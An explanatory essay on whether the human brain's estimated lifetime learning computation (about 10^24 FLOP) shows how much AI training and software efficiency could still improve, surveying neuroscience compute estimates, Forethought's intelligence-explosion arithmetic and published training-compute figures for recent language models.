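# Human brain learning efficiency as a guide to how far AI software can improve

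## The argument in outline and three kinds of efficiency

Human brain learning efficiency is how much experience, computation or energy a person's brain uses to reach a given level of skill. Researchers who forecast artificial intelligence (AI) progress compare this with what AI systems use, because the comparison seems to give a rough idea of how much AI software could improve. Software here means everything that affects an AI system's performance except the amount of computing hardware: the learning algorithms, the training data, and the techniques developers apply to a trained model. The AI systems compared are mostly large language models, which are neural networks that learn to predict text and that developers then train further on tasks such as mathematics and programming.

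Humans appear to learn far more efficiently than AI models. In *The data black hole at the center of AI* (2026), the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel estimates that a person hears and reads about 200 million tokens by adulthood (a token, the unit of text a language model reads, is about three quarters of an English word). The most capable models train on tens to hundreds of trillions. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (MacAskill and Moorhouse, 2025) puts the human advantage at very roughly 100,000 times, measured in computation rather than text. The two ratios are easy to confuse because they are similar in size, but only the computation ratio bears directly on how much computation better software could save.

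### The premises and the arithmetic

Set out in steps, the argument is:

1. The brain is a working learner: a physical system that does reach adult human competence.
2. Researchers can estimate how much computation it does on the way there.
3. AI training uses more computation, or more data, to reach comparable skill.
4. So learning algorithms better than today's must exist.
5. So AI software has at least that much room to improve, even on hardware that never changes.

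Compute is usually measured in FLOP, where one FLOP is one arithmetic operation on two numbers, and speed in FLOP/s, the number of operations per second. Ajeya Cotra's 2020 draft report on AI timelines gave the estimate of the brain's lifetime training compute that most later writers use. In Steven Byrnes's reconstruction (*Brain-inspired AGI and the “lifetime anchor”*, 2021), she multiplied 10^15 FLOP/s, a mid-range neuroscience estimate of the brain's speed, by 30 years, or about 10^9 seconds. The result is 10^24 FLOP.

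*How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025), from the research organisation Forethought, turns this into a claim about software. It imagines a future AI system that can do all the work of AI researchers and took 10^28 FLOP to train. If that system is only as skilled as a human expert, its training used 10,000 times as much computation as the expert's brain did during their upbringing, which makes it 4 orders of magnitude (OOMs, factors of ten) less efficient. The paper credits the argument to Carl Shulman and calls the estimate "a very toy calculation".

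The "equal skill" is an assumption, not a measurement, because the system is hypothetical. Forethought assumes that a FLOP is, on average, as useful for AI research in the machine as in the expert's head, partly because this fits its definition of the system. The 10^28 figure is also an assumption. An earlier Forethought note, *How Far Can AI Progress Before Hitting Effective Physical Limits?* (2025), supposed 10^29 FLOP for a then-future GPT-6 and so got 5 OOMs instead of 4, with the same estimate for the brain. The size of the gap therefore depends on the AI system one starts from, and a forecaster who expects human-level AI to need a bigger training run will find more room for improvement.

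### Sample, training compute and runtime efficiency

Premise 3 says "more computation, or more data", and the "or" hides a real difference.

*Sample efficiency* is how little data or experience a learner needs to reach a given level of skill. People usually mean this when they say that humans learn fast. Frank (2023, *Trends in Cognitive Sciences*) points out that children can reason flexibly about new tasks from an early age and quickly master unfamiliar games and devices by middle childhood, after far less data than even the smallest language models receive.

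*Training compute efficiency* is how little computation a learner needs to reach that level. The 4 OOMs above refer to this kind of efficiency, and forecasters usually mean it too when they write "algorithmic efficiency". For example, *From AGI to ASI* (2026) defines algorithmic efficiency as the compute needed to reach a certain performance threshold.

*Runtime efficiency* is how little computation a system needs, once trained, to do a given amount of work, such as answering a question or writing a program.

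An invented example shows how much one of these can improve while another gets worse. One team trains a network to identify birds from a million recordings of their calls, using each recording once. A single pass over a recording takes a million FLOP, so training takes 10^12 FLOP. A second team has only 20,000 recordings, trains the same network on each one 100 times, and gets an equally good program. A third team wants to run the program on a cheap field recorder, so it uses a network one fifth the size. It makes up for the lost capacity by training on 20 million recordings and reaches the same accuracy.

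| Method | Recordings | Passes over each | Training computation | Computation per bird identified |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Baseline | 1,000,000 | 1 | 1 × 10^12 FLOP | 300,000 FLOP |
| Heavy reuse | 20,000 | 100 | 2 × 10^12 FLOP | 300,000 FLOP |
| Small network | 20,000,000 | 1 | 4 × 10^12 FLOP | 60,000 FLOP |

Heavy reuse makes the learner 50 times more sample efficient but half as compute efficient. The small network needs more data and training computation than the baseline but is five times more efficient at runtime. Which program is most efficient therefore depends on whether data, training computation or runtime computation is scarce.

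Much of what would make AI learn from less data may resemble the heavy-reuse row. *Dissolving the deep learning sample efficiency gap* (2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, reviews the known ways of getting more out of limited data, such as repeated passes, replay of old experience and synthetic examples. It concludes that most of them improve sample efficiency by using more computation. There are exceptions, including a method the post describes that reduces the need for both data and computation. Still, if the post is broadly right, Patel's token counts don't imply that AI could be trained with a millionth of the computation, because a learner could match a child's data use and still need a larger computer than today's.

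This objection does not apply to the compute version of premise 3. If the brain learns more from each experience by rehearsing it during sleep or idle moments, the 10^24 figure already includes those operations, because it covers everything the brain does for 30 years.

There is also some dispute about what counts as a sample. AlphaZero, a game-playing program, trained on 40 million games against itself. Replying to the LessWrong post, Byrnes supposes that the program had needed only 100 real games to learn the rules and could have imagined the rest. He says he would still regard 40 million as a very important number for understanding such a system. A person who plays chess in his head has stopped attending to the world, so imagined games take up part of a human's lifetime of experience instead of adding to it. If samples are counted Byrnes's way, methods that replace real practice with vast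 amounts of simulated practice do little to narrow the gap with people. An engineer with plenty of chips and few real examples would reasonably count samples differently.

Runtime efficiency and training efficiency are linked because both depend on the size of the network, but they don't improve one for one. MacAskill and Moorhouse explain that developers of language models get the best results from a fixed amount of training compute by growing the network and its training data in about equal proportion, so an improvement that halves the network size needed also halves the data needed. Training then takes a quarter as much compute, and running the model takes half as much. By that rule, 4 OOMs of training gains would bring only 2 OOMs at runtime. Developers can also trade one kind of efficiency for the other. Patel notes that extremely wasteful training can still be worthwhile for a model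 because what it learns can be spread over billions of sessions of use. The same waste would be ruinous for a human professional, who works on one project at a time.

*Effective compute* in training is physical compute multiplied by the gain from better software since some reference date. If a developer has 10^26 FLOP and its algorithms need a tenth of the computation that last year's did, it has 10^27 FLOP of effective compute in last year's terms. *From AGI to ASI* describes better algorithms as acting like a larger fleet of hardware. Forecasters can therefore add software and hardware gains on one scale, in OOMs.

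### Energy is a separate comparison

People often also cite the brain's power use of about 20 watts, but that figure mostly reflects its hardware. Energy per operation depends on what the machine is made of, neurons or silicon, while the number of operations a task takes depends on the algorithm. Better software therefore saves electricity only by reducing the number of operations.

Byrnes calculated that simulating a brain at 10^15 FLOP/s would draw 200 kilowatts, about 4 OOMs more than a real brain. He assumed that chips perform 5 × 10^9 FLOP per joule, a figure he later flagged as doubtful. The note on physical limits puts chips in 2025 at about 10^13 FLOP per joule, which would bring the same simulation down to 100 watts. Some of that difference probably comes from different assumptions rather than progress in chips. Either way, the energy gap has shrunk by more than 3 OOMs, while the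 10^24 FLOP figure is unchanged.

Byrnes therefore warns against counting the same inefficiency twice. An estimate of the brain's computation in FLOP already converts biology into silicon's terms, so it would be a mistake to take the 4-OOM gap in training computation and then add more OOMs because machines are generally less efficient than organisms. For similar reasons, Forethought counts improvements in chip technology separately from improvements in software.

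### A proof that something is possible, or an estimate of the limit

If the 10^24 figure is right, it is an existence proof that a learner can reach adult competence with that much computation. In principle, one way to do this is to simulate a brain. Cotra's number is an estimate of the computation needed to simulate one from birth to adulthood. If the simulated brain begins with a newborn's inborn structure and has comparable experiences, it ought to end up with comparable skill.

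People who accept the arithmetic disagree by several OOMs about how close engineers could come to that amount of computation. Cotra multiplied the lifetime figure by an inefficiency factor centred on 1,000, and gave the whole approach only 5% of the weight in her forecast. One of her reasons was that 10^24 FLOP cost about $10 million in 2019, so if that were enough for a world-changing AI, some rich company would probably have built one. Byrnes answers that companies cannot run an algorithm nobody has discovered. He assumes for the sake of argument that the brain uses a learning algorithm quite unlike today's neural networks and that people eventually understand it, and on that basis he expects the factor to end up well below 1. His example is a loop of 30 neurons that passes a rhythmic signal around. Simulating every neuron takes a good deal of computation, but a programmer who knows what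 the loop is for can replace it with one line that computes a sine wave.

I find Byrnes's reply convincing as far as it goes, but it has a cost for the forecaster.

If the algorithm has not been discovered yet, the 10^24 figure indicates how little computation it might need, but not how long it will take to find.

Treating the brain's efficiency as an estimate of the effective limit requires a much stronger claim. The *effective limit* is the point past which no software improvement is possible on given hardware. Some limit must exist because, as Forethought remarks, no program will ever get the performance of a top human expert out of a basic calculator. *Headroom* is the distance in OOMs between a system's present efficiency and that limit. If the estimates hold, the brain's efficiency is reachable, but the limit could be just beyond it or far beyond it. For the hypothetical system that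 took 10^28 FLOP, a limit at 10^23 FLOP would mean 5 OOMs of headroom, and a limit at 10^18 FLOP would mean 10. The compute estimate for a human childhood is equally consistent with both.

Forecasters who want a ceiling therefore have to add to the brain figure. Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* adds 4 to 10 OOMs, for a total of 6 to 16. In a comment on the LessWrong copy, a co-author explained that the additions came from asking various people how far efficiency could improve past the brain and having others review their guesses. The co-author called the results "especially speculative".

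The two parts of that total also measure different things. The 4-OOM gap between the hypothetical system and the brain is how far computation could fall with skill held fixed. For the part beyond the brain, Forethought holds training computation fixed and asks how much more capable the result could be. It suspects that there is much less room to cut computation, because at some point too little would be left to train anything. Adding the two parts is valid only if a gain in capability has a well-defined equivalent in compute.

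### Why the ceiling matters

A ceiling on software improvement matters mainly because of the idea of a software intelligence explosion. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, defines this as a self-sustaining acceleration in AI progress with fixed compute and human labour, in which AI systems improve AI software and the better software does more research. With the hardware fixed, all the gains have to come from software, so the room left for software to improve limits the total gain.

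In Forethought's model, the ceiling also affects how fast software improves. Progress accelerates as long as each doubling of cumulative research effort produces more than one doubling of software. In the central case, it produces 1.2 doublings at the start. This number falls by a constant amount each time software doubles and reaches zero at the ceiling. It therefore drops to 1 after one sixth of the doublings between the start and the ceiling, and progress slows from then on. If the headroom were twice as large, the accelerating phase would cover twice as many doublings. The straight-line decline is an assumption, and Forethought says it could easily be wrong in either direction.

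A feedback loop might also stall long before the ceiling. MacAskill and Moorhouse accept this, but argue that knowing the ceiling is still useful, because someone who thinks the plateau is equally likely to come at any doubling along the way should expect progress to cover half of those doublings. That is a reasonable way to handle ignorance, though there is little evidence for spreading the odds evenly. In Forethought's *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026), Toby Ord similarly argues that models in which growth heads towards infinity must fail somewhere below an upper bound, but if that bound is many OOMs up, they could still describe a very large range of capabilities before they fail.

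The brain comparison does little to settle whether such an explosion starts at all. Tadepalli finds one in 49% of simulated cases. The largest source of uncertainty is how fast efficiency is improving, where efficiency means research output per unit of compute on tasks that AI already does. This measure is closer to runtime efficiency than to anything in the 10^24 calculation.

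## Neuroscience estimates of the computation in a human lifetime

The 10^24 FLOP figure is a rate multiplied by a duration, and nearly all the doubt is about the rate. Cotra's 10^15 FLOP/s draws on work by Carlsmith, a colleague at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving). In *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?* (2020), Carlsmith estimates how many FLOP/s would be enough for a computer to do any cognitive task that a human brain can do. He consulted more than 30 experts and considered four methods: counting events in the brain's biological machinery, scaling up from a part of the brain whose job a computer can already do, working from the minimum heat that computing must release, and working from how much information the brain moves around. His training is in philosophy, and he calls the resulting numbers back-of-the-envelope calculations.

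Joe Carlsmith's main range for the computing power needed to match the human brain is 10^13 to 10^17 FLOP/s. He thinks it more likely than not that 10^15 FLOP/s is enough, given the right software, and puts the chance that more than 10^21 FLOP/s is needed at under 10%.

Carlsmith compares his project to counting the bricks in an old bridge to find out whether you have enough to build another. That many bricks would be enough, but a better design might need far fewer.

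### Counting spikes

A neuron sends brief electrical pulses, called spikes, along a fibre to its junctions with other neurons, called synapses. A spike arriving at a synapse raises or lowers the receiving neuron's voltage by an amount that depends on the strength of the synapse. If the voltage crosses a threshold, the receiving neuron sends a spike too. The mechanistic method estimates how much computation it would take to imitate this process closely enough to reproduce the brain's abilities. A model can leave out anything inside a cell that doesn't change the signals the cell sends.

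The core of the estimate is the number of synapses times the average number of spikes each receives per second times the FLOP needed per spike.

| | Synapses | Spikes per second at each | FLOP per spike | Total FLOP/s |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Low | 10^14 | 0.1 | 1 | 10^13 |
| Middle | 3 × 10^14 | 0.3 | 10 | about 10^15 |
| High | 10^15 | 1 | 100 | 10^17 |

The low and high rows use the ends of Carlsmith's ranges, and the middle row takes roughly the midpoint of each range in OOMs.

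Neurons can fire more than 100 times a second, but their average rate is much lower because each spike uses energy. Carlsmith bases his firing rate mostly on a 2003 calculation by the neuroscientist Peter Lennie, which put the average in the human cortex at 0.16 spikes per second, or 0.94 on assumptions that all understate the energy a spike uses. At 1.8 spikes per second, the neurons would use more energy than the whole brain normally consumes. Electrode recordings often show higher rates, probably because they tend to pick up the most active cells. Many older estimates assumed about 100 spikes per second, which alone makes them about 2 OOMs higher than Carlsmith's.

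One FLOP per spike is enough to add one number, the strength of the synapse, to the receiving neuron's voltage. The high figure of 100 allows for more detail. For example, the engineer Rahul Sarpeshkar counts 40 FLOP for how a synapse's effect develops over about 20 milliseconds.

The estimate must also include the computation used for learning. This matters more for a lifetime total than for most uses of Carlsmith's range, because the total has to cover a brain that changes as it works. Carlsmith allows between less than 1 and 100 FLOP per spike for learning. The training method behind most modern AI takes about twice as much computation as running the same network without learning, and several of the experts he consulted favoured a similar ratio for the brain. Lennie's energy figures also support a similar ratio, since more than half of the cortex's energy goes to ordinary signalling. However,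 nobody knows what learning rule the brain uses, and Carlsmith counts this among the largest uncertainties in the method.

A brain simulation must also compute whether each neuron fires. The brain has about 10^11 neurons, 1,000 to 10,000 times fewer than synapses, but a simulation typically updates every neuron's voltage at least once a millisecond, while the synapse budget covers only the moments when a spike arrives. These two differences roughly cancel out. A simple neuron model by Eugene Izhikevich needs 13 FLOP per neuron per millisecond, or about 10^15 FLOP/s for the whole brain. The Hodgkin-Huxley equations, which track the flow of ions through the cell membrane, would take about 10^17 FLOP/s. Carlsmith thinks they include more detail than necessary and uses them as his high end.

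He adds nothing for the brain's other signals, many of which travel slowly or affect whole groups of cells at once. Glia, the brain's non-neuronal cells, are about as numerous as neurons, but by one estimate each uses only 3% as much energy as a neuron.

Estimates differ much more because of how much detail they simulate than because of how many synapses they assume. Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom estimated in 2008 that emulating a brain would take from 10^15 FLOP/s, for a model of whole groups of neurons, to 10^43, for one that follows single molecules. AI Impacts' *Brain performance in FLOPS* lists 10^18, 10^22 and 10^25 for the three levels of detail that participants at Sandberg and Bostrom's workshop found most plausible. All three are above Carlsmith's range. However, the workshop was about copying brains, and its participants were not a random sample of neuroscientists.

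### Scaling up from the eye

The functional method avoids the question of detail by looking at what a piece of brain does. The best-known example is the roboticist Hans Moravec's estimate from 1988. The retina, the thin layer of tissue at the back of the eye, does the first stage of visual processing and sends the results to the brain along about a million nerve fibres. Moravec assumed that each fibre reports edges and movement in one patch of the scene. In his experience with robot vision, detecting one edge or movement took about 100 calculations. At ten updates a second, the retina's work comes to:

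1,000,000 fibres × 100 calculations × 10 per second = 10^9 calculations per second

He then multiplied this by 100,000, roughly the ratio of the brain's mass to the retina's, and got 10^14. The inventor Ray Kurzweil did the same with models of sound localisation and of the cerebellum, and got 10^14 and 10^15.

These figures fall well within Carlsmith's range, but estimates based on newer models of the retina do not. Researchers have since trained neural networks to predict the spikes that retinal cells produce. Carlsmith calculates that two of these networks need about 10^7 and 10^8 FLOP/s per output cell, compared with the 1,000 that Moravec allowed. Scaled up to the whole brain, this gives 10^16 to 10^20 FLOP/s, depending on whether he scales by mass, neurons, synapses or energy. He gives these estimates little weight because predicting exact spikes is a different task from detecting edges,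 and the designers may have made the networks much larger than the task needs.

Another estimate starts from image recognition. EfficientNet-B2, a network that names the objects in photographs about as accurately as people do on one standard test, uses 10^9 FLOP per image, or 10^10 FLOP/s at ten images a second. Nobody knows what share of the brain does the same job, so scaling this up to the whole brain requires a guess. A share of one part in 10,000 would imply 10^14 FLOP/s for the whole brain, and one part in a million would imply 10^16. The visual cortex also does a lot besides recognising objects. In mice, its neurons that respond to images also respond to the animal's own movements. Carlsmith treats comparisons with the visual cortex as weak evidence that his main range isn't much too low.

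### Limits from heat and communication

The limit method starts from Landauer's principle, the result in physics that erasing one bit of information releases a minimum amount of heat. Carlsmith cites a 2016 calculation by Sandberg, who divided the brain's 20 watts by 1.3 × 10^-21 joules per erasure to get a ceiling of 1.6 × 10^22 erasures per second. But the standard formula (Boltzmann's constant × temperature × the natural logarithm of 2) gives about 3 × 10^-21 joules at body temperature, which lowers the ceiling to about 7 × 10^21.

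If every FLOP erases at least one bit, the brain cannot do the equivalent of more than 7 × 10^21 FLOP/s. Today's chips are far less efficient than this limit allows. *Structural estimates of human computation*, a LessWrong post, uses the ratio for Nvidia's V100 chip, which performs one FLOP for roughly every 200,000 opportunities a transistor has to switch. If the brain also needed 200,000 erasures per FLOP, its limit would be about 4 × 10^16 FLOP/s, but there is no particular reason to think that the brain resembles a V100 in this respect.

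The principle has a loophole, because a computation can in theory avoid erasing anything. Carlsmith does not consider the method conclusive, but he thinks the true requirement is unlikely to exceed the bound, partly because several experts were confident of this on other physical grounds. The bound also explains why the very high emulation figures are a poor guide to what the brain computes. A computer that tracked every molecule at 10^43 FLOP/s would perform 21 OOMs more computation than the heat limit allows the brain, and nearly all of it would go into simulating chemistry.

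The communication method compares brains and computers by how much information they move around. AI Impacts measures this in traversed edges per second (TEPS), which for a brain is roughly the number of times per second that a signal crosses a connection. It estimates 0.18 to 6.4 × 10^14 TEPS for the human brain. In a small sample of computers, it found about 1.7 billion TEPS for every 10^12 FLOP/s. If the brain has the same ratio, it does the equivalent of 10^16 to a few times 10^17 FLOP/s. That assumption is very uncertain, because engineers chose the balance between arithmetic and communication in those machines for their own reasons. Carlsmith discusses the method only briefly and says he has not vetted its estimates.

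### Whether one neuron is a whole network

The most serious evidence for a higher figure concerns dendrites, the branches on which a neuron receives most of its inputs. The one-FLOP model only adds those inputs together, but in real dendrites, inputs can amplify one another and a branch can produce its own spikes.

Beniaguev, Segev and London (2020), in *Single Cortical Neurons as Deep Artificial Neural Networks*, tested how large an artificial network has to be to imitate one neuron. They fed random patterns of input to a detailed computer model of a pyramidal cell from layer 5 of the cortex, and trained networks to predict the cell's output millisecond by millisecond. An accurate network needed seven layers of 128 channels each, and it captured 94.6% of the variance in the cell's voltage. When they removed the currents that depend on NMDA receptors from the model, a single hidden layer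 of 128 units was enough. *ELSC's In the Spotlight*, a page from their brain research centre at the Hebrew University, equates one cortical neuron to 600 to 900 of the simple units in artificial networks.

Carlsmith calculates that the seven-layer network does about 10 million multiply-and-add steps per millisecond, or 2 × 10^10 FLOP/s. For 10^11 neurons, that comes to 2 × 10^21 FLOP/s, about 4 orders of magnitude above the top of his range.

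There are several reasons to be cautious about that number. Beniaguev and colleagues say a much smaller network might do the same job, so their result is an upper bound on the neuron's complexity. They also required the network to predict the exact timing of spikes and the voltage between them, but the brain may need much less precision. The network was trained to match a simulated neuron, because nobody can yet record all of a living neuron's inputs at once. Carlsmith adds that even if predicting a system takes a large model, the system can't necessarily do everything the model can. For example, predicting a hurricane takes a supercomputer, but a hurricane can't run a supercomputer's programs.

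Multiplying by all 10^11 neurons also overstates the total, because about 80% of the brain's neurons are in the cerebellum, and most of those are small granule cells with comparatively few synapses. Even if the granule cells did no computation, the total would fall only by a factor of five, which is less than one OOM.

Dendrites branch like a tree, so the number of places where inputs can interact cannot exceed the number of inputs. This suggests a more general limit on how much computation dendrites add. Carlsmith gives a toy example in which each addition takes 1 FLOP and each interaction step takes 10. A neuron that adds up 1,000 inputs at a single point takes 1,010 FLOP. If ten branches each process 100 inputs first, the total is 1,120. Even a branch for every input would raise the total only about elevenfold. But these totals assume that the model processes every input at every time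 step, which weakens the argument. If most synapses need no computation most of the time but the branches need updating every millisecond, a few hundred branches could still raise the brain's total by a factor of several hundred.

Carlsmith also discounted the result in 2020 because it was new and unpublished, but it has since appeared in a journal as *Single cortical neurons as deep artificial neural networks (2021)*. It is still unclear how much of this complexity the brain uses, and ELSC leaves that question to future work. Beniaguev and colleagues proposed a good test, which is to teach a real layer 5 neuron to do something their network could learn, such as recognising handwritten digits. Paul Christiano, one of Carlsmith's advisers, was very sceptical that a single neuron could do it.

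### Byrnes's graphics card

Steven Byrnes thinks Carlsmith's middle figure is too high. In *Thoughts on hardware / compute requirements for AGI*, he argues that an ordinary gaming graphics card will probably be plenty to run artificial general intelligence (AGI) at human level and speed. He starts from Carlsmith's count of spikes arriving at synapses, lowers the top of the range from 10^15 to 10^14 per second, and concludes that 10^14 FLOP/s is a "very conservative upper bound". Nvidia's RTX 4090, a gaming card, does 8.3 × 10^13 FLOP/s. He also argues that memory is not an obstacle. The brain has about 100 trillion synapses, but he estimates that it holds at most about 100 billion bits of learned information, which would fit in 12.5 gigabytes.

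The estimate follows from the view behind his 30-neuron loop, which is that a lot of neural machinery may exist because cells have no simpler way to produce a rhythm, hold a value steady or cancel out noise. Carlsmith gives a similar example from computing. Someone who didn't understand a V100 chip might count one FLOP per transistor per clock cycle and get 2 × 10^19 FLOP/s, but the chip delivers about 10^14. He also cites evidence that the activity of thousands of neighbouring neurons often varies along only about ten dimensions, as if many cells together represented a few quantities.

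These are reasons to expect savings, but nobody has demonstrated such savings on a whole nervous system. The worm *C. elegans* has only 302 neurons, and biologists have had a map of their connections since 1986. Yet according to Carlsmith's 2020 account, no simulation behaved like the real worm across a wide range of situations. Computing power does not seem to be the main obstacle, which fits Byrnes's view. But if researchers can't simulate a worm accurately, they also can't show which details of a human brain a simulation can leave out.

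A commenter on Byrnes's post accepts 10^14 spikes per second as the better median but objects to the hardware comparison. Only a few synapses are active at any moment, and graphics cards handle such sparse operations very differently from neurons. A card that had to fetch one byte from memory for each spike would need to move 100 terabytes per second, far more than any gaming card can. A better program might not work spike by spike, and Byrnes is presumably relying on that possibility.

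That makes his figure awkward to use as a measure of the brain. It describes an efficient program that someone would still have to write, so it already includes part of the improvement that forecasters want to estimate. Carlsmith's mechanistic range is closer to what the brain physically does. Treating 10^14 as the brain's own rate and then adding more OOMs because engineers could streamline the brain's methods would count some of the same savings twice.

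### From a rate to a lifetime

Eighteen years is about 5.7 × 10^8 seconds, and 30 years is about 9.5 × 10^8. The last column of the table compares the 30-year total with the 10^28 FLOP used to train Forethought's hypothetical AI system.

| Rate | Total over 18 years | Total over 30 years | Gap to a 10^28 FLOP system |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Low: 10^13 FLOP/s | 5.7 × 10^21 FLOP | 9.5 × 10^21 FLOP | 6 OOMs |
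| Central: 10^15 FLOP/s | 5.7 × 10^23 FLOP | 9.5 × 10^23 FLOP | 4 OOMs |
| High: 10^17 FLOP/s | 5.7 × 10^25 FLOP | 9.5 × 10^25 FLOP | 2 OOMs |

Choosing 30 years instead of 18 increases the total by a factor of 1.7, or about 0.2 OOMs. Leaving out sleep would make even less difference. The choice of computation rate changes the total by 4 OOMs, and each OOM added to the rate reduces the gap by one OOM. None of the totals includes the computation that went into the brain's evolution.

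The gap can disappear for estimates outside the main range. At about 10^19 FLOP/s, a 30-year upbringing takes as much computation as the hypothetical training run. If every neuron needed the seven-layer network of Beniaguev and colleagues, the upbringing would take about 2 × 10^30 FLOP, about 200 times as much as the training run, and imitating the brain in that way would show no room for improvement. Carlsmith's stated confidence doesn't rule this out. He thinks 10^15 FLOP/s is more likely than not enough, which supports a gap of at least 4 OOMs at slightly better than even odds. He is over 90% confident that 10^21 FLOP/s is enough, but that is 2 OOMs above the rate at which the gap closes.

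Forethought's 2025 papers still use 10^24 FLOP for a human upbringing, a figure that dates from 2020.

### Whether FLOP is a fair unit

Carlsmith estimates how many FLOPs a digital computer would need to reproduce what the brain's neurons do, and does not claim that the brain itself performs floating-point arithmetic. He assumes that the computer has enough memory, and fast enough access to it, to keep its arithmetic units busy, but real computers often don't. When Izhikevich ran a large brain simulation, he lacked the roughly 10,000 terabytes of memory needed to store all the synaptic strengths, so he used extra arithmetic to regenerate the simulated brain's wiring at every time step.

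Most computers keep memory and arithmetic apart and spend time and energy moving data between them. A brain doesn't have this problem, because it stores what it has learned in the same synapses that process its signals. A FLOP count doesn't include the time and energy spent moving data. If the brain's way of learning depends on accessing every synapse at once, software on ordinary chips might not be able to match it with the same 10^24 FLOP. Part of the apparent software gap would then be a hardware gap, which matters for forecasts that hold hardware fixed.

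The rules for counting also differ, and applying either rule to both the brain and the AI system would narrow the gap between them. The mechanistic estimate counts a synapse only when a spike arrives, whereas counts for AI systems usually include every multiplication, even by zero. Cerebras, which sells chips designed to skip these wasted multiplications, says they make up 50 to 98% of the total. Leaving them out would cut an AI system's total by a factor of between 2 and 50. Alternatively, one could count every synapse in the brain at every millisecond, as some brain simulations do. At one FLOP each, that comes to 10^17 to 10^18 FLOP/s, which reduces the gap to the 10^28 FLOP system to between 1 and 2 OOMs.

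Precision has a smaller effect, in the opposite direction. Carlsmith guesses that 8-bit numbers would be adequate for synapses, while a standard FLOP uses 32 bits. An operation in the brain's total therefore probably represents less computation than one in the machine's, so counting them equally makes the gap look slightly narrower than it is.

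## AI training runs and running costs compared with the brain

The 4-OOM gap is between the human brain and a hypothetical AI system trained with 10^28 FLOP. Published estimates for existing models are much lower. The research institute Epoch AI estimates training compute for well-known models and grades its confidence in each figure. The table compares some of its estimates with the 10^24 FLOP of a human upbringing.

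| Model | Training compute | Epoch's confidence | Multiple of 10^24 FLOP | Gap |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| DeepSeek-V2 | 1.0 × 10^24 FLOP | Treated as known | 1 | 0 OOMs |
| GPT-4 | 2.1 × 10^25 FLOP | Low precision | 21 | 1.3 OOMs |
| Llama 3.1-405B | 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP | High precision | 38 | 1.6 OOMs |
| GPT-4.5 | 6.4 × 10^25 FLOP | Low precision | 64 | 1.8 OOMs |
| Claude Opus 4 | 1.5 × 10^26 FLOP | Speculative | 150 | 2.2 OOMs |
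| Grok 4 | 5 × 10^26 FLOP | Not graded | 500 | 2.7 OOMs |

Epoch bases its best estimates of training compute on the product of a network's size and its amount of training data. For GPT-4, it used the hardware and the length of the run instead. Where developers disclosed too little for either method, it often estimated compute from the model's benchmark scores. On models whose training compute was known, this last method was off by a factor of 2.2 on average, which is small compared with the uncertainty about the brain. But estimates made from benchmark scores can't show how efficiently a model learned, because Epoch has to assume a typical efficiency to calculate them.

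As of September 2026, Epoch AI still listed the training run for Grok 4, a 2025 model from xAI, as the largest known. There seem to be no published estimates of similar quality for the leading closed models of 2026, whose developers keep such details private. A LessWrong post, *Model size scaling in 2023-2031*, gives an informal guess of 1.3 × 10^27 FLOP, which it says "probably" applies to Anthropic's Mythos 5 and "possibly" to OpenAI's GPT-5.5. That would be 3.1 orders of magnitude above the brain.

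All these totals cover only the final training run. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5 but GPT-6 probably won't* explains that the experiments leading up to that run take additional compute. Leaving them out seems fair here, because developers use experiments to search for a good way to train, and the brain's total leaves out the corresponding search by evolution.

### Why the ratio is not an efficiency gap

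DeepSeek-V2, a Chinese language model from 2024, took about as much computation to train as the central estimate for a person. This doesn't show that the two learn equally efficiently, because they learned different things. DeepSeek-V2 was trained on text about far more subjects than anyone studies, but nobody would have called it a replacement for an educated adult. Measuring the efficiency gap requires comparing the computation each needs to learn the same skill.

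The ratio also depends on how much developers spend. Epoch AI estimates that training compute for leading language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020, which increases the ratio by 0.7 OOMs a year. But the computation needed for a fixed level of performance has been falling about threefold a year, according to *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*. On that trend, matching GPT-4 would have taken 2 × 10^25 FLOP in 2023 and less than 10^24 by 2026. The gap for any one skill can therefore shrink even as the gap for the largest training run grows.

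The largest training run does not necessarily produce the best model. GPT-5 took less training compute than GPT-4.5. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* reports that Grok 4 was not considered markedly better than GPT-5 or Claude Opus 4, even though it was trained on a record amount of data. If Claude Opus 4 is about as skilled as Grok 4, and Epoch's speculative figure for its training compute is right, that level of skill takes 150 times the brain's total rather than 500.

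The hardest adjustment is for breadth. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* notes that by early 2023 the best models already had more general knowledge than any living person, so a fairer human counterpart might be a group of specialists. Suppose each specialist needs 30 years of brain activity at 10^15 FLOP/s. One can count the full 30 years for every specialist, or imagine a very long-lived person who has one 18-year childhood and then spends 12 years on each field. The second method is closer to how a model learns, because a model also learns the basics only once.

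| Fields credited to the model | Total with separate upbringings | Grok 4's multiple | Total with one childhood | Grok 4's multiple |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 9.5 × 10^23 FLOP | 530 | 9.5 × 10^23 FLOP | 530 |
| 10 | 9.5 × 10^24 FLOP | 53 | 4.4 × 10^24 FLOP | 110 |
| 100 | 9.5 × 10^25 FLOP | 5 | 3.9 × 10^25 FLOP | 13 |
| 1,000 | 9.5 × 10^26 FLOP | 0.5 | 3.8 × 10^26 FLOP | 1.3 |

Crediting the model with expertise in 1,000 fields removes almost all of the gap. That is generous, because it assumes the model knows each field as well as a professional with 12 years of training. It also isn't clear that a forecaster should give this credit at all. An automated AI researcher doesn't need to know maritime law, for example, and a training run that left it out might be cheaper. But if language models acquire general reasoning ability by reading widely, cutting that reading would save little.

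But the true gap could be much larger than 500 for skills that people have and models lack. The brain's total includes learning to see, walk and handle objects. It also includes learning on the job. Olin-Ammentorp (2025) points out in *More than MACs* that the brain has no separate training phase and can use new information immediately. In *The data black hole at the center of AI*, Patel argues that some jobs, including software engineering, constantly present problems unlike anything in a model's training data. If a model lacks a skill, its training compute is only a lower bound on what today's methods would need to produce that skill.

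### What a trained model costs to run

The comparison reverses once training is over. A language model performs about 2 FLOP, a multiplication and an addition, for each parameter it uses to process a token. Many large models are mixtures of experts, which use only some of their parameters for each token. Mistral (2026) lists 52 billion active parameters, out of 1.05 trillion, for its open model Mistral Large 4, so each token takes about 10^11 FLOP.

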